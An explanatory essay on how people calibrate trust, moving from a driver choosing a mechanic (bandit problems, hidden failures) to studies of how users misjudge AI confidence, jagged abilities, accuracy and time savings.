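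Overtrust doesn't last in the same way. If the mechanic succeeded only 30 per cent of the time, every driver with this prior would eventually stop hiring him, after about two repairs on average, because hiring him would show her how bad he was. Undertrust also corrects itself if the driver's belief is too low but still above the threshold. A driver who thinks a mechanic succeeds 65 per cent of the time, when the true rate is 90 per cent, keeps hiring him, so she usually finds out that he is better than she thought.

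With the earlier stakes of B = 2 and L = 3, the driver who leaves the good mechanic gives up an average of 1 per repair. But at her belief of 0.57, she expects to lose 0.14 by hiring him again, so she is right to refuse if she is thinking only about the next repair. If she expects to need three more repairs, she should give him another chance. If he does the first one well, her belief rises to 0.625, and the option of using him for the other two is worth 0.33 to her. She thinks there is a 0.57 chance that he will do the first one well, so the option is worth 0.19 to her now, which is more than the 0.14 she expects to lose on the first repair.

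Mathematicians call this kind of choice a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. A gambler faces two machines and doesn't know how often either pays out. Each pull wins or loses money and teaches her about that machine only. Rothschild's *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (1974) applies the problem to a seller who doesn't know how many customers will buy at each price. According to Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi's *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (2010), Rothschild showed that a seller who chooses from a finite set of prices may never learn the truth about demand, even if she follows the best possible policy. An unlucky run of sales at the better price can make her abandon it permanently.

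Rothschild's seller discounts the future, meaning she values money less the later it arrives. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) notes that the result depends on this. Kelly proved in 1981 that without discounting, the corresponding policy leads to complete learning. An impatient trustor may therefore be right to accept some risk of lasting undertrust, because the losses from more testing would come now and the benefits only later. The driver who ignored her future repairs, rather than just discounting them, stopped learning too soon.

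Harrison and colleagues study sellers who make the same mistake by always choosing the price that looks best for the next customer. In one of their examples, the seller knows that one of two demand curves is correct. At a price of 1, half of the customers buy under either curve, so if she settles on that price, she will never learn from her sales which curve is correct. The driver who refuses to hire the mechanic is in a similar position, because nothing she then observes depends on how good he is.

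Two modified versions of the short-sighted policy do much better. Harrison and colleagues prove that with either one, a seller's total loss compared with a seller who knows the true demand stays limited on average, however many customers she serves. The driver could try something similar by letting the mechanic she doubts replace her wiper blades, for which her threshold is only 0.2. This would help only if his work on wipers indicates how well he would work on brakes.

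### When failures are hidden

A driver leaves a bad mechanic because she notices his failures. Suppose instead that some of his bad repairs look fine to her, and she counts them as good. If q is his real success rate and v is the share of his failures that she notices, his success rate will appear to be

1 − (1 − q)v

Suppose a mechanic succeeds 30 per cent of the time and a driver notices half of his failures. His apparent success rate is then 0.65, which is above her threshold of 0.6, so she has no reason to leave however many repairs she sees. With more experience, she becomes surer of the wrong figure and her gap approaches +0.35. Her overtrust in this mechanic can last indefinitely if she notices fewer than 57 per cent of his failures.

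Delay has a similar effect for as long as it lasts. Suppose a taxi firm sends the same mechanic one car a week, and his bad repairs take ten weeks to fail. If the firm starts from Beta(4, 2) and counts every car that comes back running as a success, its belief will be 14/16, or 0.88, after ten repairs. By then the firm will have lost 15 on average, and the first failure will only just be appearing.

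Failures can also stay hidden because checking costs money. In *Trust, but verify?*, Goeschl and Jarke (2014) had 152 people play a trust game in fixed pairs for 12 rounds. In each round the trustor could take a safe 15 tokens or trust her partner, who could then leave her with 30 tokens or cheat and leave her with 5. In one version she automatically saw what her partner did, in another she could check for free, and in the third she could check for 5 tokens. Her partner never knew whether she had checked.

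| | Automatic information | Free checks | Checks cost 5 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rounds in which trustors trusted | 63.9% | 69.4% | 70.6% |
| Share of those rounds in which they saw the outcome | 100% | 100% | 46.9% |
| Trustors' share of the pair's earnings in the last six rounds | 44.7% | 44.8% | 39.0% |

The differences in how often people trusted were not statistically significant. Trustors who had to pay for checks made most of them in the early rounds, and they cut back only if they had seen the trustee behave well. This would have been sensible if trustees were consistent, but trustees realised that checks were becoming rarer, and more of them cheated in the second half. The trustors' stated beliefs about their partners did not differ from those in the other versions, so they did not allow for the extra cheating. Among people who still trusted in the final round, those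 who had to pay for checks were more confident in their partners than those who could check for free, though these groups had only 11 and 8 people.

These results fit only half of Fetchenhauer and colleagues' hypothesis about repeated games. Trustees behaved worse when trustors had less information, but trust didn't fall. The reason may be that these trustors could buy information whenever they wanted it, and their early checks had usually reassured them.

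Experience can correct a mistaken belief about a trustee unless acting on that belief cuts off the evidence against it. The table applies this to beliefs on the wrong side of the trust threshold, assuming the trustor learns a good deal from what she sees.

| | She recognises failures when they happen | Most failures look like successes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She learns of outcomes whether or not she relies | Experience corrects both errors | Overtrust survives |
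| She learns of outcomes only when she relies | Undertrust survives | Both errors survive |

A driver choosing a mechanic is often in the bottom right-hand cell, because she hears nothing about the garages she avoids and can't inspect the work of the one she uses.

### Learning to read a machine's confidence

People who use AI systems can learn from outcomes too. In an exploratory analysis, *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that people who saw the outcomes followed an AI adviser more over time, but followed it less right after its advice had hurt their results. Neither pattern appeared among people without feedback, who couldn't tell whether the advice was helping them.

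Learning to interpret an AI's confidence in its own answers is harder. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave 200 people 50 trials each. In each trial, participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer, judged whether the AI was right, and immediately found out. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so the animation was no help, and the supposed AI was right exactly half the time. Participants could do better than chance only by working out what its confidence figures meant.

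The AI's confidence figures meant different things in four versions of the task, and each participant saw only one. In one version, the AI was so overconfident that the best strategy was to accept an answer only if its stated confidence was above 75 per cent.

| The AI's stated confidence | Best strategy | Participants' accuracy in trials 1–10 | Accuracy in trials 41–50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
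| Standard | Accept above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Accept above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Accept above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Accept below 50% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for an AI's overconfidence or underconfidence very well. They accepted 62 per cent of the overconfident AI's wrong answers at first, but only 19 per cent by the end. They had much more trouble with the reversed AI, which was more likely to be right when it reported low confidence. With that AI, 44 per cent of participants got 60 per cent or fewer of the last 20 trials right, compared with fewer than 15 per cent of participants with the others.

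Li and Steyvers describe what people learned with a formula that turns the AI's stated confidence, c, into the participant's belief that it is right, v:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w·log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is baseline trust, the participant's general tendency to believe the AI, and w is how strongly she responds to its stated confidence. If b = 0 and w = 1, she takes the stated confidence at face value. A negative w means she trusts the AI less when its stated confidence is higher.

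After each trial, the model compares the belief with the outcome and adjusts b and w in proportion to the error. Suppose a participant begins with baseline trust b = 0.62 and w = 0.6, about average for the overconfident version. When the AI reports 90 per cent confidence, she believes there is a 0.87 chance that it is right. If it is wrong, her baseline trust falls by about 0.40, to 0.22. Her belief in an answer with 50 per cent confidence then drops from 0.65 to 0.55. By the end of the experiment, this belief had fallen to 0.13 in the overconfident version, which was still too high because the overconfident AI was almost always wrong when it reported 50 per cent.

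People who learned to read the reversed AI began with much the same assumptions as those who didn't, but they adjusted w about 30 times as fast after the AI's errors. The others ended with w close to zero, meaning that they had stopped treating high confidence as a good sign but had not realised it was a bad one.

These results are impressive for a task that took about nine minutes, but the task was unusually easy to learn from. An ideal observer could have used the confidence figures to tell right answers from wrong ones 97 per cent of the time, and the AI never changed. Li and Steyvers acknowledge that learning would probably be harder if feedback came late or not at all. They also note that people can often check an AI's answer themselves, which their participants couldn't do.

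Immediate feedback helped because participants could still remember the confidence figure when they found out whether the answer was right. Someone who learns in March that an AI's sales forecast from January was wrong has probably forgotten how confident the AI was, and may have used it for hundreds of other things since. Participants also found out whether the AI was right even when they had rejected its answer, which is the full feedback that corrected most of the pessimism in Fetchenhauer and Dunning's experiment.

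In ordinary use, people often don't find out whether the answers they reject were right. Suppose someone uses the underconfident AI from the experiment and accepts only answers with more than 50 per cent confidence. Nearly all of the answers she accepts will be right, so she will have no reason to change her rule. She will also reject half of the AI's right answers and never find out. If she follows the same rule with the overconfident AI, a third of the answers she accepts will be wrong. She can learn from the mistakes she notices, but if a wrong answer looks plausible and nobody checks it, she will count it as a success.

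## Why do people misjudge which tasks an AI can do?

Even a user who checks every answer an AI gives her learns only about the tasks she has tried, and she has to generalise to the rest. People do the same with one another. A driver whose mechanic has rebuilt her gearbox will trust him to change her wiper blades, because someone who can do a hard job can usually do an easy one of the same kind. This reasoning often fails for AI systems, which may solve a problem that most people can't and then get something wrong that a child would get right.

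### An inference that works for people

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) model this reasoning in *Human Learning about AI*. The person judging assumes that each worker has a single level of ability and each task a single level of difficulty. Success on a hard task is then strong evidence of high ability, and failure on an easy one strong evidence of low ability. School examiners use models of this kind to estimate pupils' proficiency.

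Suppose half of all mechanics are skilled. Skilled mechanics rebuild 60 per cent of gearboxes properly and fit 99 per cent of wiper blades properly. For unskilled mechanics, the figures are 10 per cent of gearboxes and 90 per cent of wiper blades. A driver who knows these figures and sees how one job turned out can work out how likely the mechanic is to be skilled, and how likely they are to do the other job properly.

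| What the driver sees | Chance that he is skilled | Chance that he would rebuild a gearbox properly | Chance that he would fit wiper blades properly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| A good gearbox repair | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.98 |
| Well-fitted wiper blades | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| A botched gearbox repair | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| Botched wiper blades | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.91 |

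Suppose she judges an AI by the same table. It translates 90 per cent of technical documents properly, a task she considers as hard as rebuilding a gearbox. It counts the objects in a photograph correctly only half the time, a task she considers as easy as fitting wiper blades. If she first sees a good translation, she will put the AI's chance of counting correctly at 0.98, a gap of +0.48. If she first sees it miscount, she will put its chance of translating a document properly at 0.15, a gap of −0.75. Her arithmetic is right both times, but she wrongly assumes that one ability lies behind both tasks and that what is easy for people is easy for the AI.

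*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) suggests that people make such mistakes because they base their expectations on the mental processes behind human performance, such as common sense and awareness of one's own thinking. Current AI models lack some of these processes, so a good result from a model doesn't imply the other abilities it would imply in a person.

### How uneven AI ability is

Researchers call the unevenness of AI abilities jaggedness. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could beat people at some demanding tasks but struggled with seemingly basic ones.

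How hard a task is for people is still often a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gave six leading models 85 visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1 per cent. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6 per cent, and Claude Fable 5, which does very well on reasoning and coding benchmarks, solved 3.5 per cent. All six are older than Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the newest models may do better. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a finding that robots succeed at only 12 per cent of real household tasks. The Decoder's *The curse of knowledge means smarter AI models aren't better at understanding* reports that most models in one study easily answered the questions on the US medical licensing exam that human candidates failed most often.

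People's skills are uneven too. A mechanic can be excellent with brakes and hopeless with gearboxes. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines jaggedness relative to people. A model's score on each task is the number of standard deviations it falls above or below the human average, with extreme values capped. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of those scores. It is 0 for a model that is equally far above people at every task, or equally far below them.

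In one example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on visual puzzles. With only two tasks, the jaggedness index is half the difference between the scores, or 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 and 0.47 above average on the same tasks, so its index was 0.91. The newer model was better at both tasks and less jagged, but two tasks are too few to tell whether models are becoming less jagged in general.

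An AI model can improve without its abilities becoming more even. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares an AI's knowledge to a bridge on pylons, where long spans sag, and assumes that a user's tasks are equally likely to fall anywhere along it. Suppose the spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80 per cent of the distance on the long spans, so the average she experiences is 6.8 metres. If she can tolerate an average of only 6, the 5-metre figure would mislead her. Doubling the number of pylons cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres and makes the whole bridge safer, but she still spends 80 per cent of the walk on the weaker spans. A user who could see the pylons could choose tasks on the short spans and avoid those on the long ones.

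An AI's performance can be uneven and still be partly predictable. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes research that used profiles of AI models' abilities to predict how the models would do on unfamiliar tasks. Users usually lack such profiles and rely on their own sense of what is difficult.

### The human generalization function

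In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) make these inferences measurable. They define the human generalization function as a person's belief that a model will answer one question correctly, given how it answered another.

In their survey, Vafa and colleagues asked people to estimate the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, then showed them how it had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 examples, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks in subjects ranging from law to logic. With most randomly chosen pairs of questions, nobody changed their estimate. To find more useful pairs, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which ones would change people's beliefs, and used more of those pairs in the next round.

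BERT could then predict how people would generalise from new pairs. Given one pair that changed most respondents' beliefs and one that didn't, it would rank the first as more likely to change beliefs about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. So people generalise in fairly consistent ways. BERT also predicted that people would revise their beliefs more often after a wrong answer (46 per cent) than after a right one (32 per cent).

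Consistent beliefs can still be wrong, and this can make a more capable model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and a second that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user who realises that the first model can do only arithmetic will give it only arithmetic, and its answers will always be right. If she concludes that the second can do all mathematics and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of its answers will be wrong.

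To look for this effect in real models, they scored how well people's beliefs, as BERT estimated them, matched eight models' answers. The score for each answer is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the belief that it would be right, and α is the loss from a wrong answer divided by the gain from a right one, L/B. The user's trust threshold is then α/(1 + α). After averaging and rescaling, a perfect score is 1.

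| Model | Threshold 50% | Threshold 90% | Threshold 95% | Threshold 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, came first when right and wrong answers mattered equally and last when wrong answers counted most heavily. The evidence for its last place is much weaker. GPT-4 trailed the far smaller Alpaca by only 0.013, and each score came from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so the difference could be chance. At a threshold of 99 per cent, the score depends almost entirely on how strongly people believed in answers that turned out to be wrong. Judging from the scores, this belief averaged roughly 60 per cent for both models. The table is better evidence that GPT-4 lost its clear lead when wrong answers counted heavily.

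All eight models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores can't describe current systems. People may still generalise in the same way as they did then, though Vafa and colleagues expected that this could change as people learned more about AI.

### Carrying human difficulty over to AI

Dreyfuss and Raux (latest version February 2025) tested whether people judge AI by human ideas of difficulty. They used 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from international school tests and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. Adults answered 67 per cent correctly on average. In August 2023, ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82 per cent correctly and failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty.

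They then paid people for accurate predictions. One group of 222 estimated the chance that a randomly chosen person had solved each problem, and another group of 911 did the same for ChatGPT. Predictions about ChatGPT averaged 80 per cent, two points below its actual success rate. But people gave it about a 90 per cent chance on the easiest problems, roughly 10 points too high, and 65 per cent on the hardest, roughly 15 points too low.

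How hard a problem was for people also affected what participants learned from a single result. After seeing ChatGPT solve a problem, they raised their belief that it would solve another one more if the first was hard for people, and after seeing it fail, they lowered that belief more if the problem was easy. Difficulty had about twice as large an effect after a success as after a failure. If the share of adults who failed a problem was 80 percentage points higher than for another, seeing ChatGPT solve it raised participants' belief by about 13 points more.

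Difficulty affected predictions about ChatGPT only half as much as it affected predictions about people. This may be because participants thought of ChatGPT as a person who is unusually good at mathematics. In support of this explanation, the most optimistic tenth of those who judged people made very similar predictions.

Another experiment tested whether practice would correct these beliefs. Participants gave each of 60 problems to a person or an AI, then learned whether the answer was right. People solved 78 per cent of the easy problems and 23 per cent of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66 per cent of both. Participants then assigned ten more problems of each kind. Giving the easy ones to people and the hard ones to the AI would produce 14.4 correct answers on average, compared with 13.2 from the AI alone and 10.1 from people alone.

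When Dreyfuss and Raux gave the AI a name, Morgan, and a human-like logo, 34 per cent of participants used it for everything and 55 per cent chose the best split. When they presented it as a "black box", 15 per cent used it for everything and 73 per cent chose the best split. In their theory, someone who judges what is hard for an AI entirely by what is hard for people never settles on a split, because she concludes that whichever does better at one kind of problem must be better at both. Most participants did choose a split, so they can't have relied entirely on human difficulty. The groups were also small, with 117 people in total. In an earlier sample of 309, the black-box presentation again reduced overuse but didn't lead more people to choose the best split, perhaps because many misjudged which problems people found hard.

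The third experiment used Dewey, a chatbot that matches parents' questions to answers people have checked. It sometimes picks the answer to a different question. The 905 participants, who were parents or expecting a child, saw three useful answers and then two useless ones. For some participants, the useless answers were mistakes a person might make, such as answering a question about the best brand of car seat with advice on where to install one. Others saw stranger mistakes, such as answering the same question with advice on baby food.

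Both groups saw equally useless mistakes, but the strange ones lowered people's estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80 per cent more. Afterwards, 39 per cent of those who saw strange mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49 per cent of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3 per cent of the first group and 3.3 per cent of the second used the chatbot, but that is only about 6 people and 15. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that participants read too much into the strange mistakes, because Dewey measures similarity differently from people and most of its answers are very useful.

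A user who knows little about an AI may judge which tasks it can do by how hard those tasks are for people. This isn't necessarily irrational, because the user needs some basis for a guess and human difficulty is familiar. Learning about each task separately would avoid the resulting errors but take longer.

### When the pattern is easy to see

More recent experiments only partly agree. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues showed 577 US adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. The tool failed at one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning $0.50 for each success.

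More errors lowered the average bid, from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. People who had seen the AI fail at easy diagrams bid $0.23 on average, against $0.25 for those who had seen it fail at hard ones. Anthis and colleagues had expected a larger difference, and this one wasn't statistically significant. But errors on easy diagrams lowered people's general expectations of how useful AI would be to them more than errors on hard ones did.

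They suggest that people may accept an AI with unfamiliar strengths if those strengths are clear to them. Their participants saw the diagrams in order of difficulty, or in reverse order, which made the pattern easier to notice. In Li and Steyvers's experiment, by contrast, participants had to discover the reversed AI's pattern over 50 trials, and many never did. Some of the effect may also not show up in average bids, because someone who has watched the tool fail at simple diagrams could bid less for those and more for complex ones.

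People also carry beliefs about an AI's accuracy from one task to the next. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use a simulated AI whose accuracy differed between correcting grammar, planning travel and answering questions about pictures. Participants who rated its accuracy 10 percentage points higher than others did at the end of one task rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. They then changed their beliefs in response to evidence from the new task only about half as fast as Bayes' rule requires.

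Biswas and colleagues expected rational users to reset their beliefs for each task. That seems too strict, since a system that is good at grammar may well be better than average at planning trips. Carrying a belief over from one task to another is a mistake only if users overestimate how closely performance on the two is related. An earlier study, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), suggests that people often make this mistake. Its participants expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence against this.

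### Right on average and wrong every time

Suppose a garage owner is considering using an AI for four tasks. She assumes it will struggle with what she finds hard and manage what she finds easy. The stakes are the same as before, B = 2 and L = 3, so her trust threshold is 0.6 for each task.

| Task | Actual trustworthiness | Trust belief | Gap | What she does | Average cost of the error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
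| Summarise a 300-page repair manual | 0.95 | 0.50 | −0.45 | Refuses, wrongly | 1.75 |
| Translate a German service bulletin | 0.90 | 0.55 | −0.35 | Refuses, wrongly | 1.50 |
| Count the bolts in a photograph | 0.40 | 0.80 | +0.40 | Relies, wrongly | 1.00 |
| Check a photographed belt against a diagram | 0.35 | 0.75 | +0.40 | Relies, wrongly | 1.25 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 | | |

The owner's average estimate is exactly right, but she makes the wrong decision every time. If she does each task once, she loses 2.25 on average, whereas the right choices would have gained her 3.25. Her beliefs are so poor at discrimination that she would have done better with no opinion about the individual tasks. Someone who knew only that the AI succeeds 65 per cent of the time would use it for all four and gain 1 on average.

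A researcher who asked her only about the two photographs would report that she overestimates AI by 0.40, while one who asked only about the two documents would report that she underestimates it by the same amount. Both would have measured her beliefs accurately, so a claim such as "people overestimate AI" is incomplete unless it specifies the tasks.

It also has to specify how often each task comes up. If three-quarters of the owner's work is split equally between the two photograph tasks, and the rest is split equally between the document tasks, her average gap is +0.20, although her beliefs haven't changed. Benchmark averages also depend on the mix of tasks. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), another version of Gans's work, recommends that AI companies report performance separately for each category of task, so that organisations can weight the results by the work they do.

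## When do people overestimate AI?

Anyone who claims that people overestimate AI has to specify what they overestimate and on which tasks. A user may be too sure that an AI's answer is right, expect the AI to save her more time than it does, or think too highly of the work she does with its help. She can make one of these mistakes without the others, so the evidence for each has to come from different experiments.

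### Answers that sound right

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it gives each option a probability. Researchers can use these probabilities to measure the model's confidence, but users normally see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared models' confidence with people's confidence in the models' answers. They gave exam questions to GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, and trivia questions to a small version of GPT-4o. Each of 301 participants then saw 40 questions with one model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

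In the first experiment, participants read the models' ordinary explanations and could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. The table shows the chance of being more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

| | The model's own probabilities | People reading its explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 75% | 59% |
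| PaLM 2, exam questions | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o, trivia questions | 78% | 59% |

The probabilities contained a good deal of information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but very little of it reached the participants. Those who thought they knew a subject well weren't clearly better than the rest at spotting these answers.

People also believed too many of the answers. Steyvers and colleagues grouped the estimates into bands and compared the average estimate in each band with the share of answers that were right. The average difference for GPT-3.5 was about 29 percentage points. This measure doesn't distinguish overestimation from underestimation, but most of the error on the exam questions was overestimation.

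That figure depends partly on the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues spread them fairly evenly across the models' levels of confidence, which meant including many hard ones, and the models got only 50 to 63 per cent right. Someone who gives every answer an 80 per cent chance of being right overestimates a model by 25 points if it gets 55 per cent right, but is perfectly calibrated on an easier set where it gets 80 per cent right. So the experiment is better evidence that people can't pick out the wrong answers than of how far they overestimate chatbots in daily life. The models are also years out of date.

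The second experiment changed the explanations by having the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", with long, brief or no reasoning. Participants' confidence rose and fell with the wording. Sometimes the doubt made no sense. In one question, two carts collide and stick together, so they must have the same velocity. GPT-3.5 had the right answer, but when told to sound unsure, it wrote that the carts might not be moving in the same direction.

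People also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than an answer with only a phrase such as "I am sure". Yet they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with the long explanations (54 per cent on the same scale) than with only the phrase (57 per cent).

Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases where the wording happened to match the model's own confidence, such as "not sure" on answers to which it gave a low probability. In these cases people's confidence was better calibrated, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This only simulates a system that matches its wording to its confidence, because nobody in the experiment used one. The matched wording also didn't help people answer the exam questions themselves. Across the exam experiments they kept the AI's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they changed it, they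 were right in 33 per cent of cases, whereas the AI had been right in 39 per cent. People who know an answer is doubtful may not know a better one, though outside an experiment they might look the question up.

Matching a model's wording to its confidence helps only if that confidence is also reliable. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models, the newest from 2025, to state their confidence as a number. One of the six question sets gave a person's sex and minimum age, and asked the model to guess the person's age at death and state the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true chance comes from US life tables, so the researchers could make the task harder or easier without changing anything else.

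| | Stated confidence | Actual success rate | Gap in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All question sets | 88% | 79% | +9 |
| Age at death, within 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% | +24.6 |
| Age at death, within 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% | −11.5 |
| Age at death, reasoning models | 53.5% | 54.2% | −0.7 |
| Age at death, chat models | 66.5% | 52.8% | +13.7 |

The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and had found it in people by 1977. It appears whenever confidence changes less than accuracy does as questions get harder. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had average confidence that almost exactly matched their average accuracy.

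A user who takes such figures at face value makes the same errors as the model, and no single correction will remove them. Li and Steyvers's participants learned to discount an overconfident AI within 50 trials. But suppose a user learns from hard questions to always subtract 25 points from the model's stated confidence. If that confidence is 80.5 per cent on an easy question, she will believe 55.5 per cent, when the true figure is 92 per cent.

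### Answering instead of admitting ignorance

Outside experiments, people decide whether they know enough to answer a question, and seldom put a number on an AI's answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this decision, with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some could also ask an AI, Step 3.5 Flash, which got these questions wrong almost every time. Marcoccia and colleagues chose such questions because following good advice is sensible and wouldn't reveal overtrust.

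In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, and people who could ask it declined 6 per cent. In a repeat with prerecorded AI answers, the rates were 44 and 3 per cent. The other three experiments also paid some participants for accuracy. These participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

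| Experiment | Paid for accuracy? | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People also rated their confidence | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Reminder of the payment at each question | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI's answer appeared without a request | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
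| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some must have accepted a wrong answer from the AI when they had, or would have reached, the right one. This is unusual, since Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which people moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion.

Only one of the experiments measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. Among the unpaid participants, it averaged 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. If the scale works like a probability, average confidence was about 2 points too high without AI, where people were right 28 per cent of the time, and about 66 points too high with AI, where they were right 10 per cent of the time.

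Payment helped a little in the experiment with reminders. People who stood to gain or lose money asked the AI 4.5 times on average instead of 5.3, and they got more answers right. But they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI, and would have lost more money as a result. Gains and losses were equal, so answering was worthwhile only with at least a 50 per cent chance of being right. Paid participants without AI were right on about 46 per cent of the questions they chose to answer and would have lost about 3 cents over the six questions, compared with about 17 per cent and 36 cents for those with AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had expected the AI to weaken the effect of payment on declining, but the effects of AI and payment seemed to be independent.

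The experiments can't show how often people overtrust AI in general, because the advice was wrong by design. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed the hardest one but often got the others right. If an AI is usually right, a drop in "I don't know" answers would be a good thing.

People can also follow wrong advice without having reasoned badly. Participants never saw the name of the model, so they could judge it only from their experience of chatbots in general. Someone whose chatbot usually gets film trivia right had decent evidence for believing this one, so her trust was arguably justified, though not well-grounded. Unpaid participants may not have believed the AI at all, since they had nothing to lose by copying its answer. The paid participants' answers are better evidence of overtrust, although only a few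 cents were at stake.

### How much time AI saves

People also use AI for tasks they could easily do themselves, where they are likely to misjudge how much time it saves. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three studies with 2,691 people and 24 small tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, naming an Olympic medallist or writing a thank-you message. In the main study, 600 people predicted how long the tasks would take with and without a chatbot (GPT-4o), and 1,001 people did the tasks with or without it, assigned at random.

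| | Predicted time | Measured time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Working with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Saving | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

Even the 7.5 seconds could be chance. On the easier half of the tasks, people took 10 seconds longer with AI than without it.

People estimated their own speed accurately but misjudged the AI's. They may have forgotten the work of using it. Writing the request took 49 seconds on average, and dealing with the reply took another 38. They didn't have the same illusion about human help, expecting to save only about 11 seconds when asked to imagine assistance from a highly intelligent fellow participant. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) reports the same contrast in a study of 1,237 people.

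A slower method can still be worth choosing if it is less tiring. In the main study, people using AI rated their effort 0.62 points lower on a seven-point scale than people working alone did. Other people had predicted a drop of 0.90, because they overestimated how hard they would find working alone. The AI may also have improved the answers. Yu and colleagues excluded 4.7 per cent of the responses from people working alone as wrong or poor, compared with 2.3 per cent of those from people using AI. So a person can overestimate an AI's speed without overestimating its accuracy.

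On average, people underestimated how much they would use AI. One group, asked how they would prefer to do the tasks, chose AI for 33 per cent of them. A separate group did the tasks with a chatbot on the page and used it for 47 per cent. On the easier tasks, the figures were 20 and 38 per cent. Because different people made the predictions and did the tasks, the study measures only the average error and can't show which individuals were wrong about themselves.

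Using AI also made people more likely to use it again. In the third study, Yu and colleagues had some people do two tasks with AI and others do two alone, then let everyone choose whether to use AI for two easy tasks. Those who had started with AI used it for 44.5 per cent of these tasks, compared with 27.7 per cent for those who had started alone. The AI group was also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. The choice came straight after the first two tasks, so it may reflect only momentum, and nobody knows whether the difference would last a week.

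Experience may not correct the error, because a person who does a task with AI learns how long it took but not how long it would have taken without AI. Selective feedback similarly keeps a driver from learning about the garages she avoids. The missing comparison can also mislead professionals, including on tasks that take much longer than writing a thank-you message.

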